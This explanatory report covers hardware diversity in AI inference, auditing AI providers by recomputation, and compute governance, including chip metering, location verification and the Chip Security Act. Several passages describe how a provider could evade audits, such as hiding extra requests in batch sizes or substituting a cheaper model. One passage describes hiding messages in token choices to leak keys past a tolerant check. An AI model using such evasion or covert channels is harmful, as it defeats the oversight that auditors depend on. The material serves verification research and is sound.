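On 5 August, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The system tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

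On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty setting on its TPU servers. Claude then occasionally produced tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

In the same week, new code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and draws at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a shortcut to find those candidates on TPUs, and the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain models and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

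Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began, and was still undoing the effects of the compiler bug on 12 September. It blamed the delay partly on its mix of platforms. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random decline and pointed to no single cause. With one kind of chip, the complaints would probably have been more consistent.

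The mix of hardware was only one reason the faults were hard to diagnose. Anthropic also relied on tests that were too noisy to show the decline in quality, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three overlapping faults would be confusing even on uniform hardware.

Having several kinds of chip also helped, because the two TPU faults could not affect answers that came from Nvidia or Amazon chips. A company running only TPUs would have had the faults everywhere. Engineers also reduced the compiler bug to a short program that failed on TPUs but gave the right results on an ordinary processor (CPU), which showed that the TPU version was at fault.

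### One model from many providers

Anyone can download an open model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open models on 198 difficult science questions, changing only the company that ran the model. Every model's score varied between companies. The gaps were largest for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, which answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly at the best of 15 companies and under 40 percent at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

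Different chips explain little of this. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once, and Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. Others returned empty or unfinished replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. Mancer and AtlasCloud, the two providers that scored below 40 percent, both returned empty or unfinished replies. Dividing a model among GPUs in different ways had a measurable but small effect.

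Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a mathematics test on which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored differently depending on who ran it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies running another open model, Kimi K2. When the model called outside tools, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference copy.

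Most of the gaps would remain if all these companies used identical chips, because an operator can set the wrong reply limit on any chip. Customers would gain more from knowing the settings, but providers seldom publish them. Few developers disclose the chips they train on, either.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

An outsider can test a provider's claims with a recomputation check, rerunning a sample of the claimed work to see whether the results match. The results should differ if the provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. Two countries that agreed to limit AI development could use the same method on each other's data centres.

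Rerunning a model on the same request often gives a different answer even when nobody has cheated. Karvonen and colleagues report that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to one large model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. A mismatch therefore proves cheating only if the auditor can rule out innocent causes.

Most of those causes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the common 16-bit format called FP16 cannot hold every whole number above 2,048. Near its maximum of 65,504, the values it can hold are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers, a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

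(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. The format cannot store that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Running a language model mostly means multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A chip adds these products in parallel groups and then combines the subtotals. The grouping affects where rounding occurs, so different groupings can give slightly different totals.

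The chip's circuits determine part of the grouping. Nvidia's accelerators contain tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of a matrix. Badash and colleagues found that in FP16, tensor cores of the A100 generation add eight products to a running total and then the next eight, while tensor cores of the H100 generation add all 16 at once.

Results also depend on software. Nvidia's matrix library picks from many routines that divide the work differently, and an update can change which one it picks. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent between CUDA versions 11.8 and 12.1. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

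Batch size can affect a result because it changes the shape of the matrices, which changes the routine that the library picks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU repeating the same multiplication gives bit-identical results. Willison quotes the company explaining that answers usually differ because batch size varies with a server's load, including on servers that use CPUs or TPUs. Cankaya found that the number of other requests in the batch affected a result, but their content never did.

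These small differences matter because a model's two likeliest tokens are sometimes almost tied. If rounding changes which one ranks first, all the text that follows can change. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three Nvidia chips with the same software. At least two of the chips produced different text for 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the test. On average, the first difference came after 65 to 208 tokens.

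Buying every chip from Nvidia does not make a fleet uniform enough for a simple comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the number of GPUs can also change a model's responses, and that the problem is worst for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps.

### What an auditor needs to know

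Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in June 2026 whether honest reruns differ at random or only because nobody recorded the conditions. The tests used unmodified versions of vLLM and another popular program for running models, on Nvidia chips rented from two cloud companies.

Except for a few compressed models, the results were bit-identical whenever the chip model, software, settings and batch size matched, even on different physical cards. Cankaya traced the exceptions to routines that add subtotals from parallel calculations in whatever order the calculations finish, which varies from run to run. Switching to a different routine made one of these models repeatable.

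To let an auditor reproduce a piece of work later, a provider has to record:

- the accelerator model
- the exact weights, in the number format it used
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of CUDA, the framework and the other libraries, and any custom routines
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes while a model is serving users, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Servers that process some users' prompts while generating other users' answers must record a little more. The provider can also store a hash (a short code calculated from data) of one internal result from late in the computation. An auditor who repeats the computation exactly should get the same hash.

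An auditor can often detect a false record by rerunning the computation. If a provider names the wrong chip or hides a change of library, the rerun will usually produce different bits, because rounding errors depend on the stack that did the work.

An auditor whose chip differs from the one that did the original work loses much of this signature. Cankaya reran work on a different generation of chip and compared the effect of changing each setting with the difference the chips alone caused. A ratio near 1 means the difference between chips hid the change in the setting.

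| What the provider changed | Size of the effect, relative to the difference between chips | Detectable on a different chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | yes |
| Routine for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another | 10.5 | yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | no |
| Matrix routine for compressed weights | 0.99 | no |
| Number of chips sharing each layer's work | 0.90 | no |

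The batch size matters to an auditor because a provider could hide extra work by slipping unreported requests into a batch. Auditors can save time by feeding a finished answer through the model in one pass instead of regenerating it token by token. But when Cankaya did this on the same type of chip the provider had used, the batch size used to write the answer was undetectable.

### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

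An auditor without the right chip could use a program that imitates it. Cankaya built an emulator that runs on a CPU and copies each rounding step of Nvidia's hardware and software. One of its tables takes up 4 gigabytes because it lists the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input to one mathematical function. Cankaya also catalogued which routine Nvidia's closed matrix library uses for each matrix shape.

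The emulator reproduced parts of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on four Nvidia chips: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. With open-source matrix routines, all of the tens of millions of values that Cankaya compared matched. With Nvidia's closed library, the emulator failed in one kind of case. When the H100 processed a text of 100 tokens, the library switched to an undocumented routine, and 38 percent of the values in one calculation differed. The mismatch disappeared in the next test, at 250 tokens.

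Badash and colleagues had separately reproduced the tensor cores' arithmetic on a CPU. They needed to know only the type of GPU, and their simulators matched the chips on all 100,000 random blocks. They did not attempt a whole model, which also involves attention and other steps.

Both projects cover only Nvidia's chips. Other researchers have measured how AMD's chips round numbers, and Cankaya expects the same approach to work on them, but nobody has yet shown that it does for a whole model. Cankaya's reported tests also stop at Nvidia's Hopper generation and leave out the newer Blackwell chips, which already supply more of the world's AI capacity.

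The emulator also covers only running models, not training them. Training adds more steps in which the order of addition can vary between runs, although repeatable alternatives exist and leading developers tend to prefer them. Most leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The emulator does not yet handle that design, though Cankaya got bit-identical results by rerunning such models on real chips.

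### How many samples are enough?

Emulation is slow, so it is useful only if an auditor can check a small part of the work. Suppose a fraction p of a provider's records are false and the auditor picks k of them at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − p, so all k are honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of records are false and the auditor checks 3,200 of them, the chance is

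1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

Reliability engineers use the same arithmetic to work out how long to test a system. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an auditor needs about 3,200 samples whether the provider answered a million requests or a trillion.

Cankaya estimates the computation needed for 3,200 samples of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The raw arithmetic would take three current server CPUs about a day. Emulation would need at least ten times as much, or at least 30 CPUs. The raw arithmetic is about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to serve a day's traffic on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many model providers.

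Checking a sample of records works well against widespread cheating, such as giving every thousandth customer a cheaper model, but it is poor at finding rare events. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 samples have a 0.3 percent chance of including one, and a single request might be enough to send out a stolen secret. Auditors also cannot sample work that the provider never declared, so they would need other evidence to detect it, such as data from a monitor on the data centre's network connections.

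The formula also assumes that the auditor can tell a false record from a true one. If a looser check wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest samples, it would raise about 32 false alarms among 3,200 samples. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, the same samples would include about three false records, and the provider could explain away each of them as rounding.

### Allowing for rounding differences

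Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates rounding by adding up evidence from many tokens. A model draws each token at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the whole sequence of draws. If the provider and auditor use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same tokens. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent matched.

The auditor runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model. Wherever the trusted copy would have chosen a different token, the auditor scores how close the provider's token came to being chosen. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or setting. The auditor then averages the scores so that no single token decides the result.

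This method detected heavy compression of a model's weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory. The provider only needs to send its normal output and the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested how much mixing hardware weakens the check. They pooled honest results from different Nvidia chips and different ways of dividing the model, then tested whether faulty results could still be detected. For two of their three models, mixing the hardware made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, large faults remained easy to find, but the standard score missed the two smallest, which were an increase in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that chose at random between the top two candidates for 1 percent of tokens. When the auditor had the same chip, software and division of the model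 as the provider, the check found both within a few thousand tokens.

This advantage of uniformity is real but small. Scoring methods that give more weight to rare large gaps also recovered much of the sensitivity lost on mixed hardware. For that model, the largest differences between honest runs came from using different software on the same type of chip. These were about as large as the differences caused by compressing the working memory, so the auditor had to decide whether to treat that software as honest.

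A tolerant check leaves some room for hidden messages. As a rough illustration, suppose a provider could choose freely between two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions. Each choice would carry one bit, so a billion tokens would carry 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. That is far too little to smuggle out a large model's weights quickly, but enough for passwords or encryption keys. Cankaya argues for exact matching on these grounds, because a statistical check can limit such a channel but cannot eliminate it.

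### Making different chips agree

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses the harder case of training, where small differences build up over many steps. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. Sometimes, though, two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 0.4999 and the other gets 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1.

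To fix this, the trainer logs which way it rounded each value near a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of Nvidia GPU and got exactly the same trained weights from every pairing of trainer and auditor, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for the language model GPT-2, with 117 million.

If the two sides get different results, they can find the exact step where the results first differed. Each side saves hashes of its weights at regular intervals. They compare the hashes from halfway through the training run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a million saved points, this takes about 20 comparisons.

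Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the log came to about 20 megabytes per training step. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting. Today's largest models are thousands of times bigger than GPT-2 and train on many chips at once, which Srivastava and colleagues left for future work. A dishonest trainer might also choose its logged rounding directions to steer the result slightly. Srivastava and colleagues think this could not plant a chosen backdoor, but say the risk needs more study.

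Cooper and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026 with ReproFuse, a set of matrix routines that make every chip add in the same order. The routines use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard, instead of the tensor cores, whose internal rounding differs between generations. They also group the additions based only on the shape of the problem. Software normally picks whichever routine runs fastest on the chip being used. When the researchers allowed this on three chips, the settings matched across the chips for only three of nine problem shapes.

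The matrix multiplications gave bit-identical results on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the full text of every answer was identical on all three chips. In the other, the answer to one problem differed. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to attention, which still used chip-specific routines.

With ReproFuse, a typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long as on the tensor cores when the model was writing an answer, and 5.6 times as long when it was reading a prompt. ReproFuse was still 1.17 to 3.1 times faster overall than LayerCast, an earlier method that made answers mostly but not perfectly repeatable. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

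In principle, the routines could give identical results on any maker's chips that implement the arithmetic standard correctly, though no one has shown this yet. If it worked, auditors would need the chips to share an arithmetic standard but not a supplier. This resembles the open interfaces that Geer and colleagues wanted for Windows.

### Identical hardware or a good record?

An auditor can check work done on a mixed fleet if the provider records the configuration used for each job and the auditor has the same chips or exact emulators of them. A uniform fleet needs a record too, since the software version and batch size can change the results even when every chip is an H100. But a uniform fleet is less work to audit, because each additional accelerator design requires another chip or emulator.

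That saving currently favours Nvidia, because there seems to be no public emulator that reproduces a whole model's arithmetic on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips. An auditor could use real chips, but if the only source were the company under audit, the auditor would need some other assurance that the chips were what the company said. The auditor would also need assurance about the record itself, though the chip could supply part of that through attestation, a signed statement of its identity and software.

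Matching hardware also has a drawback, because a bit-identical result shows that a provider ran the program it declared but not that the program was correct. If auditors had rerun Claude's faulty answers on TPUs with the same compiler, settings and batch size, they would probably have got the same wrong tokens, and the provider would have passed. The bug showed up when engineers ran the code on a CPU. Ariane 5's identical units likewise shared a fault. It therefore helps to use the provider's exact configuration when checking for dishonesty and to add a different one when looking for mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a customer could have two competing training services audit each other, which would be a useful test if the services ran different stacks.

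Every rerun also requires the model's exact weights, and a company may refuse to share them because another copy would give thieves another target. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, and the auditor would not need to own any particular chip. These methods are still extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about half an hour for a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters, which implies about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer.

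An auditor can also lose information when results become too uniform. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give the same answer at any batch size, but they reduce a server's output by about 20 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on them in the serving program SGLang, and DeepSeek reports little slowdown from similar routines in its V4 models. With such routines, a provider no longer has to record its batch sizes, but an auditor can no longer tell from the results whether the provider added unreported requests. Similarly, if routines gave identical results on every chip, an auditor could not tell from the results which chip did the work. Cankaya suggests that a provider might have to use routines whose results do change with whatever property the inspectors need to check.

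## Does a dominant chip supplier give governments a point of control?

An auditor can rerun only the work that a provider declares, so the checks described so far depend on someone knowing which chips exist, where they are and who uses them. Some governments and researchers hope to learn this from the chips and the few companies that make them. They call this approach compute governance, the use of computing power ("compute") to monitor or restrict AI. Nvidia's dominance might help, since an official who wants a new feature in most of the world's accelerators would need to persuade only one company.

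### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or code

The main argument comes from Sastry and other AI policy researchers, who wrote in 2024 that compute can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need buildings, cooling and electricity. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw 70 megawatts. That much power shows up on an electricity meter, whoever made the chips. Small projects are easier to hide. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That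 is an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Compute is excludable, meaning that a government can keep someone from getting it. Chips have to be made in factories, whereas a stolen algorithm can be copied for free. High-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023, according to figures O'Gara and colleagues cite, so rules for them need not affect phones or cars. The US export controls that began in October 2022 define restricted chips by performance, not by brand.

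Refusing to sell a chip achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. A single dominant designer can prevent that, but so can a single factory that makes every designer's chips, or several designers who all obey the same government.

Compute is quantifiable because anyone who knows a chip's speed can estimate how much arithmetic it could have done. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them could reach the threshold in

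10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

A real run would take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. The calculation works for any maker's chips, but the threshold needs regular revision. Ansari notes that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, or 16-fold in two years. None of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

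The concentrated supply chain gives governments two points of control, the chip designer and the manufacturer. A designer can add features to every accelerator it sells. It can also change the firmware on chips that customers already own, if they install the update and the chips have the necessary circuits. TSMC, the manufacturer, cannot alter a chip after it leaves the factory, but it can count the chips it makes and could refuse to manufacture a design that lacked a required feature. Control through TSMC would cover more companies' chips, because it also makes those of Nvidia's American rivals.

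Only the first point of control depends on Nvidia's dominance. A government could use the second even if ten designers had equal shares of the market, but it would need influence over a Taiwanese company.

### Which controls are ready?

Policy proposals often refer to meters or off switches on chips without asking whether anyone can build them. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed the proposals and grouped them into 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules. Each received one of four ratings:

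- currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists
- near-term: engineers still have work to do, but it needs no basic research
- requires R&D: it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype
- speculative: it is only a concept

The table gives the ratings for five of the monitoring mechanisms and adds how much each one needs the chip's designer.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Help needed from the chip designer |
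|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | currently deployable | none |
| Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity | currently deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term | some, for readings from the chips |
| Electricity monitoring | currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | none |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | near-term | none |
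| A meter on the chip that counts operations | requires R&D | essential |

The mechanisms closest to being ready for use depend least on the chip designer, so a government could adopt them even in a market with many chip makers. They also have gaps. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Each cloud provider's records cover only that provider, and a customer can split a job between several.

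A meter on the chip would close some of these gaps. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can shut off essential circuits when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Another puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but makes the whole system depend on one part. The cheapest would reuse counters that the H100 already has. Ansari thinks these offer the weakest protection, because they were designed for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

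A treaty would depend most on the mechanisms that are least developed. Ansari lists chip meters, hardware that enforces limits, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Rival states could not rely on a cloud company's records, because either state might pressure its own companies to falsify them. Ansari thinks it would be enough for the hardware to show evidence of tampering, even if it could not prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency works to a similar standard when it inspects nuclear sites.

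Ansari cites estimates that chip meters will take 18 months to four years to complete, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Counting from April 2026, when the paper appeared, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

Market growth could shorten the second stage. If sales of AI computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest two years would make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84 percent, of all capacity ever sold. A meter in every new chip would therefore cover most capacity within two years. The other 16 percent, the accelerators already in use before the change, would have no meters, which would be a large gap in a treaty.

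### How a timed signal limits where a chip can be

Location verification has come closer to becoming US law than any other idea of this kind. It is meant to catch chips that exporters ship legally to one country and smugglers then move to another.

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its circuits and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

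No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server can be no more than

d = 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. An answer after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 900 kilometres of the server. If the nearest restricted country is 1,500 kilometres from the server, the chip cannot be there.

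The round-trip time sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 300 kilometres away would need at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip and might easily take 6. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the distance the server must allow for, so servers have to be fairly close to the chips they check. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

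An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer. Forwarding the server's request to a smuggled chip in another country would only add travel time. The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's private key, because any computer near the server could then sign responses for the chip.

An owner can also leave the chip disconnected. A chip that doesn't respond might have been smuggled, have a broken cable or be in a data centre that stays offline for security. To interpret a missing response, a government needs a register of exported chips and a rule about what happens when one stops responding.

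None of this requires a single chip maker. The same servers could time any chip that can store a key and sign a number, as long as its designer guards the keys properly.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to show that the chips have not gone to forbidden destinations.

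The Chip Security Act has become less specific about how to verify a chip's location. In July 2025, the options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) included timed signals through a "trusted, landmark server" and certification by an American company that it kept continuous control of the chips. The next month, Representative Bill Huizenga filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025) that would have required every covered chip to permit location verification within a year.

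The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allows periodic inspections, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose among the methods. If it chose inspections, it would depend much less on Nvidia, because an inspector can count any company's chips without the designer's help.

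Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that inspections on a regular schedule give an owner time to move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The March version of the bill also gives the department a year to require basic protections, up from 180 days in the original. Stronger protections could take about four years, with two for an assessment and two more to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rules could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

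The March version would also require reports to the Commerce Department when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip. But it lets the department decide whether to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. Without that register, officials would struggle to notice when a chip stopped responding.

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July news report on the senator's website, listed it among three chip measures that senators planned to add. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Beijing denounced the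 plan, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three measures to the defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for them. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text but expected to do so within days.

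A measure can pass the Senate as part of the defence bill and still not become law. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers first. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, Faisal writes, and negotiators removed it from the bill.

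### Could Nvidia track its chips?

Nvidia's trade group and, reportedly, its own staff have given Congress different answers about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

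Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the magazine's request to confirm the account. But Nvidia has since shown that it can do at least part of what the bill would require. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

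On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its verification software compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to answer senators' questions about export controls.

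Nvidia's confidence and the trade group's doubts may both be reasonable, because they could concern different problems. It is fairly easy to report where a willing customer's chips are, but harder to get a true location from an owner who has physical possession of the chip, plenty of time and a reason to lie. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

The requirement is also narrow. It does not cover American cloud companies' data centres abroad, foreign buyers that do not rent out chips, or anyone who bought Nvidia chips from a smuggler. But it did not need an act of Congress. One supplier changed its terms for a whole class of customers, and a government would struggle to get a dozen suppliers to do the same as quickly.

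### Smuggled chips and rented chips

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Location verification would help investigators see which shipments had gone missing, and so which distributors to question, but it would not stop the missing chips from working.

Licensing chips would give a government far more control than tracking them does. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would run only with a valid cryptographic licence, so a smuggled chip would become useless when its licence expired. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect. However, anyone who held or stole the licensing keys could turn off chips around the world.

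Chinese companies can use chips without smuggling them by renting time on accelerators in other countries. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are still where the exporter sent them. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, and the AI Overwatch Act also addresses the problem. Huizenga's June 2026 version of the chip security measure, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), covers chips that someone has illegally "accessed" as well as diverted. Enforcing such rules depends on cloud companies checking their customers' identities, and the chip's maker contributes little to that.

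### Chips that Nvidia does not make

Nvidia's cooperation gives the United States no information about Huawei's chips, which overtook Nvidia's in China after the pause in official exports. The United States therefore lost some of its control by using it. A government that withholds chips gives the buyer a reason to develop its own. Once the buyer does, threats to withhold chips are less effective, and the government has fewer of its own country's chips to monitor.

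O'Gara and colleagues suggest a bargain that might avoid this. If regulators could reliably see where chips were and what they were doing, they might allow more sales, and companies would have a reason to accept the monitoring. The AI Overwatch Act would leave less room for this bargain with China, because it would ban sales of the best chips there for 18 months, whatever monitoring a buyer accepted. Its supporters can reply that slowing China's AI industry matters more than being able to monitor it, and that nobody has yet shown that the monitoring would withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat it.

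So far, the loss of leverage has been small, because Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Factories are the main limit on how fast that share can grow, since Huawei cannot simply send its designs to TSMC. The MATCH Act aims to tighten this limit by restricting chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Faisal reports that it would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules, and that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement for US permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands has a lot to lose by aligning its rules.

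In-house chips cause a different problem, because the supplier can also be the main user. Nvidia usually sells its chips to others, so it can report on its customers. Google designs its TPUs, owns most of them and runs them in its own data centres, so it would mostly be reporting on itself. A regulator could also ask TSMC or Broadcom, which both help to make the chips, how many Google had received, but neither would know what Google was doing with them.

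### Relying on the company being regulated

The company that designs most of the chips knows the most about what they can do. Officials who want to know if a tracking feature is practical have to ask Nvidia, which pays to build it and may lose sales as a result. The difference between the trade group's letter and Foster's account shows how much can depend on who asks and whether they understand the answer.

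Nvidia also has the money to shape the rules. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies were pressing the White House to remove or weaken the China provisions of the new defence bill. By the end of November, Nvidia said it trusted Congress to limit which chips it could export and how many. The change came after weeks of scandal over reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, so it may not last.

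A government has a lot of influence over Nvidia while Nvidia needs its goodwill, but less when officials fear that strict rules will cost the country its lead in AI. Several competing suppliers would ease that fear, since one company's troubles would not threaten the whole industry. Officials could also compare what the suppliers told them. If AMD built a feature that Nvidia had called impossible, officials would know that Nvidia was wrong. Mills's report gives reason not to expect too much from competition, because rivals with the same interest can lobby together.

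### Would a few suppliers serve as well as one?

Several suppliers would also give a government a point of control for most purposes, if they all answered to it. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, and together with Huawei they make up nearly the whole market. A rule that applied to all four American companies would cover at least 83 percent of the world's AI capacity, compared with 65 percent for a rule that applied only to Nvidia. US export controls already work this way, because they apply to any chip above a certain performance.

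More suppliers would make chips harder to track. Each supplier has its own firmware and its own way of storing keys, so officials would have to test several tracking systems. If three companies' tracking worked well and a fourth's did not, smugglers would choose the fourth company's chips. The government would need a minimum standard and regular tests, much as aviation regulators hold every aircraft maker to the same rules.

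Regulators could avoid some of this work. Ansari notes that proposals for guard processors recommend open designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the component that checks the rest of the chip's software. If several companies used the same design, the regulator would not have to study a different one for each. But the companies would also share any flaw in it, which would recreate part of the monoculture inside the safety feature.

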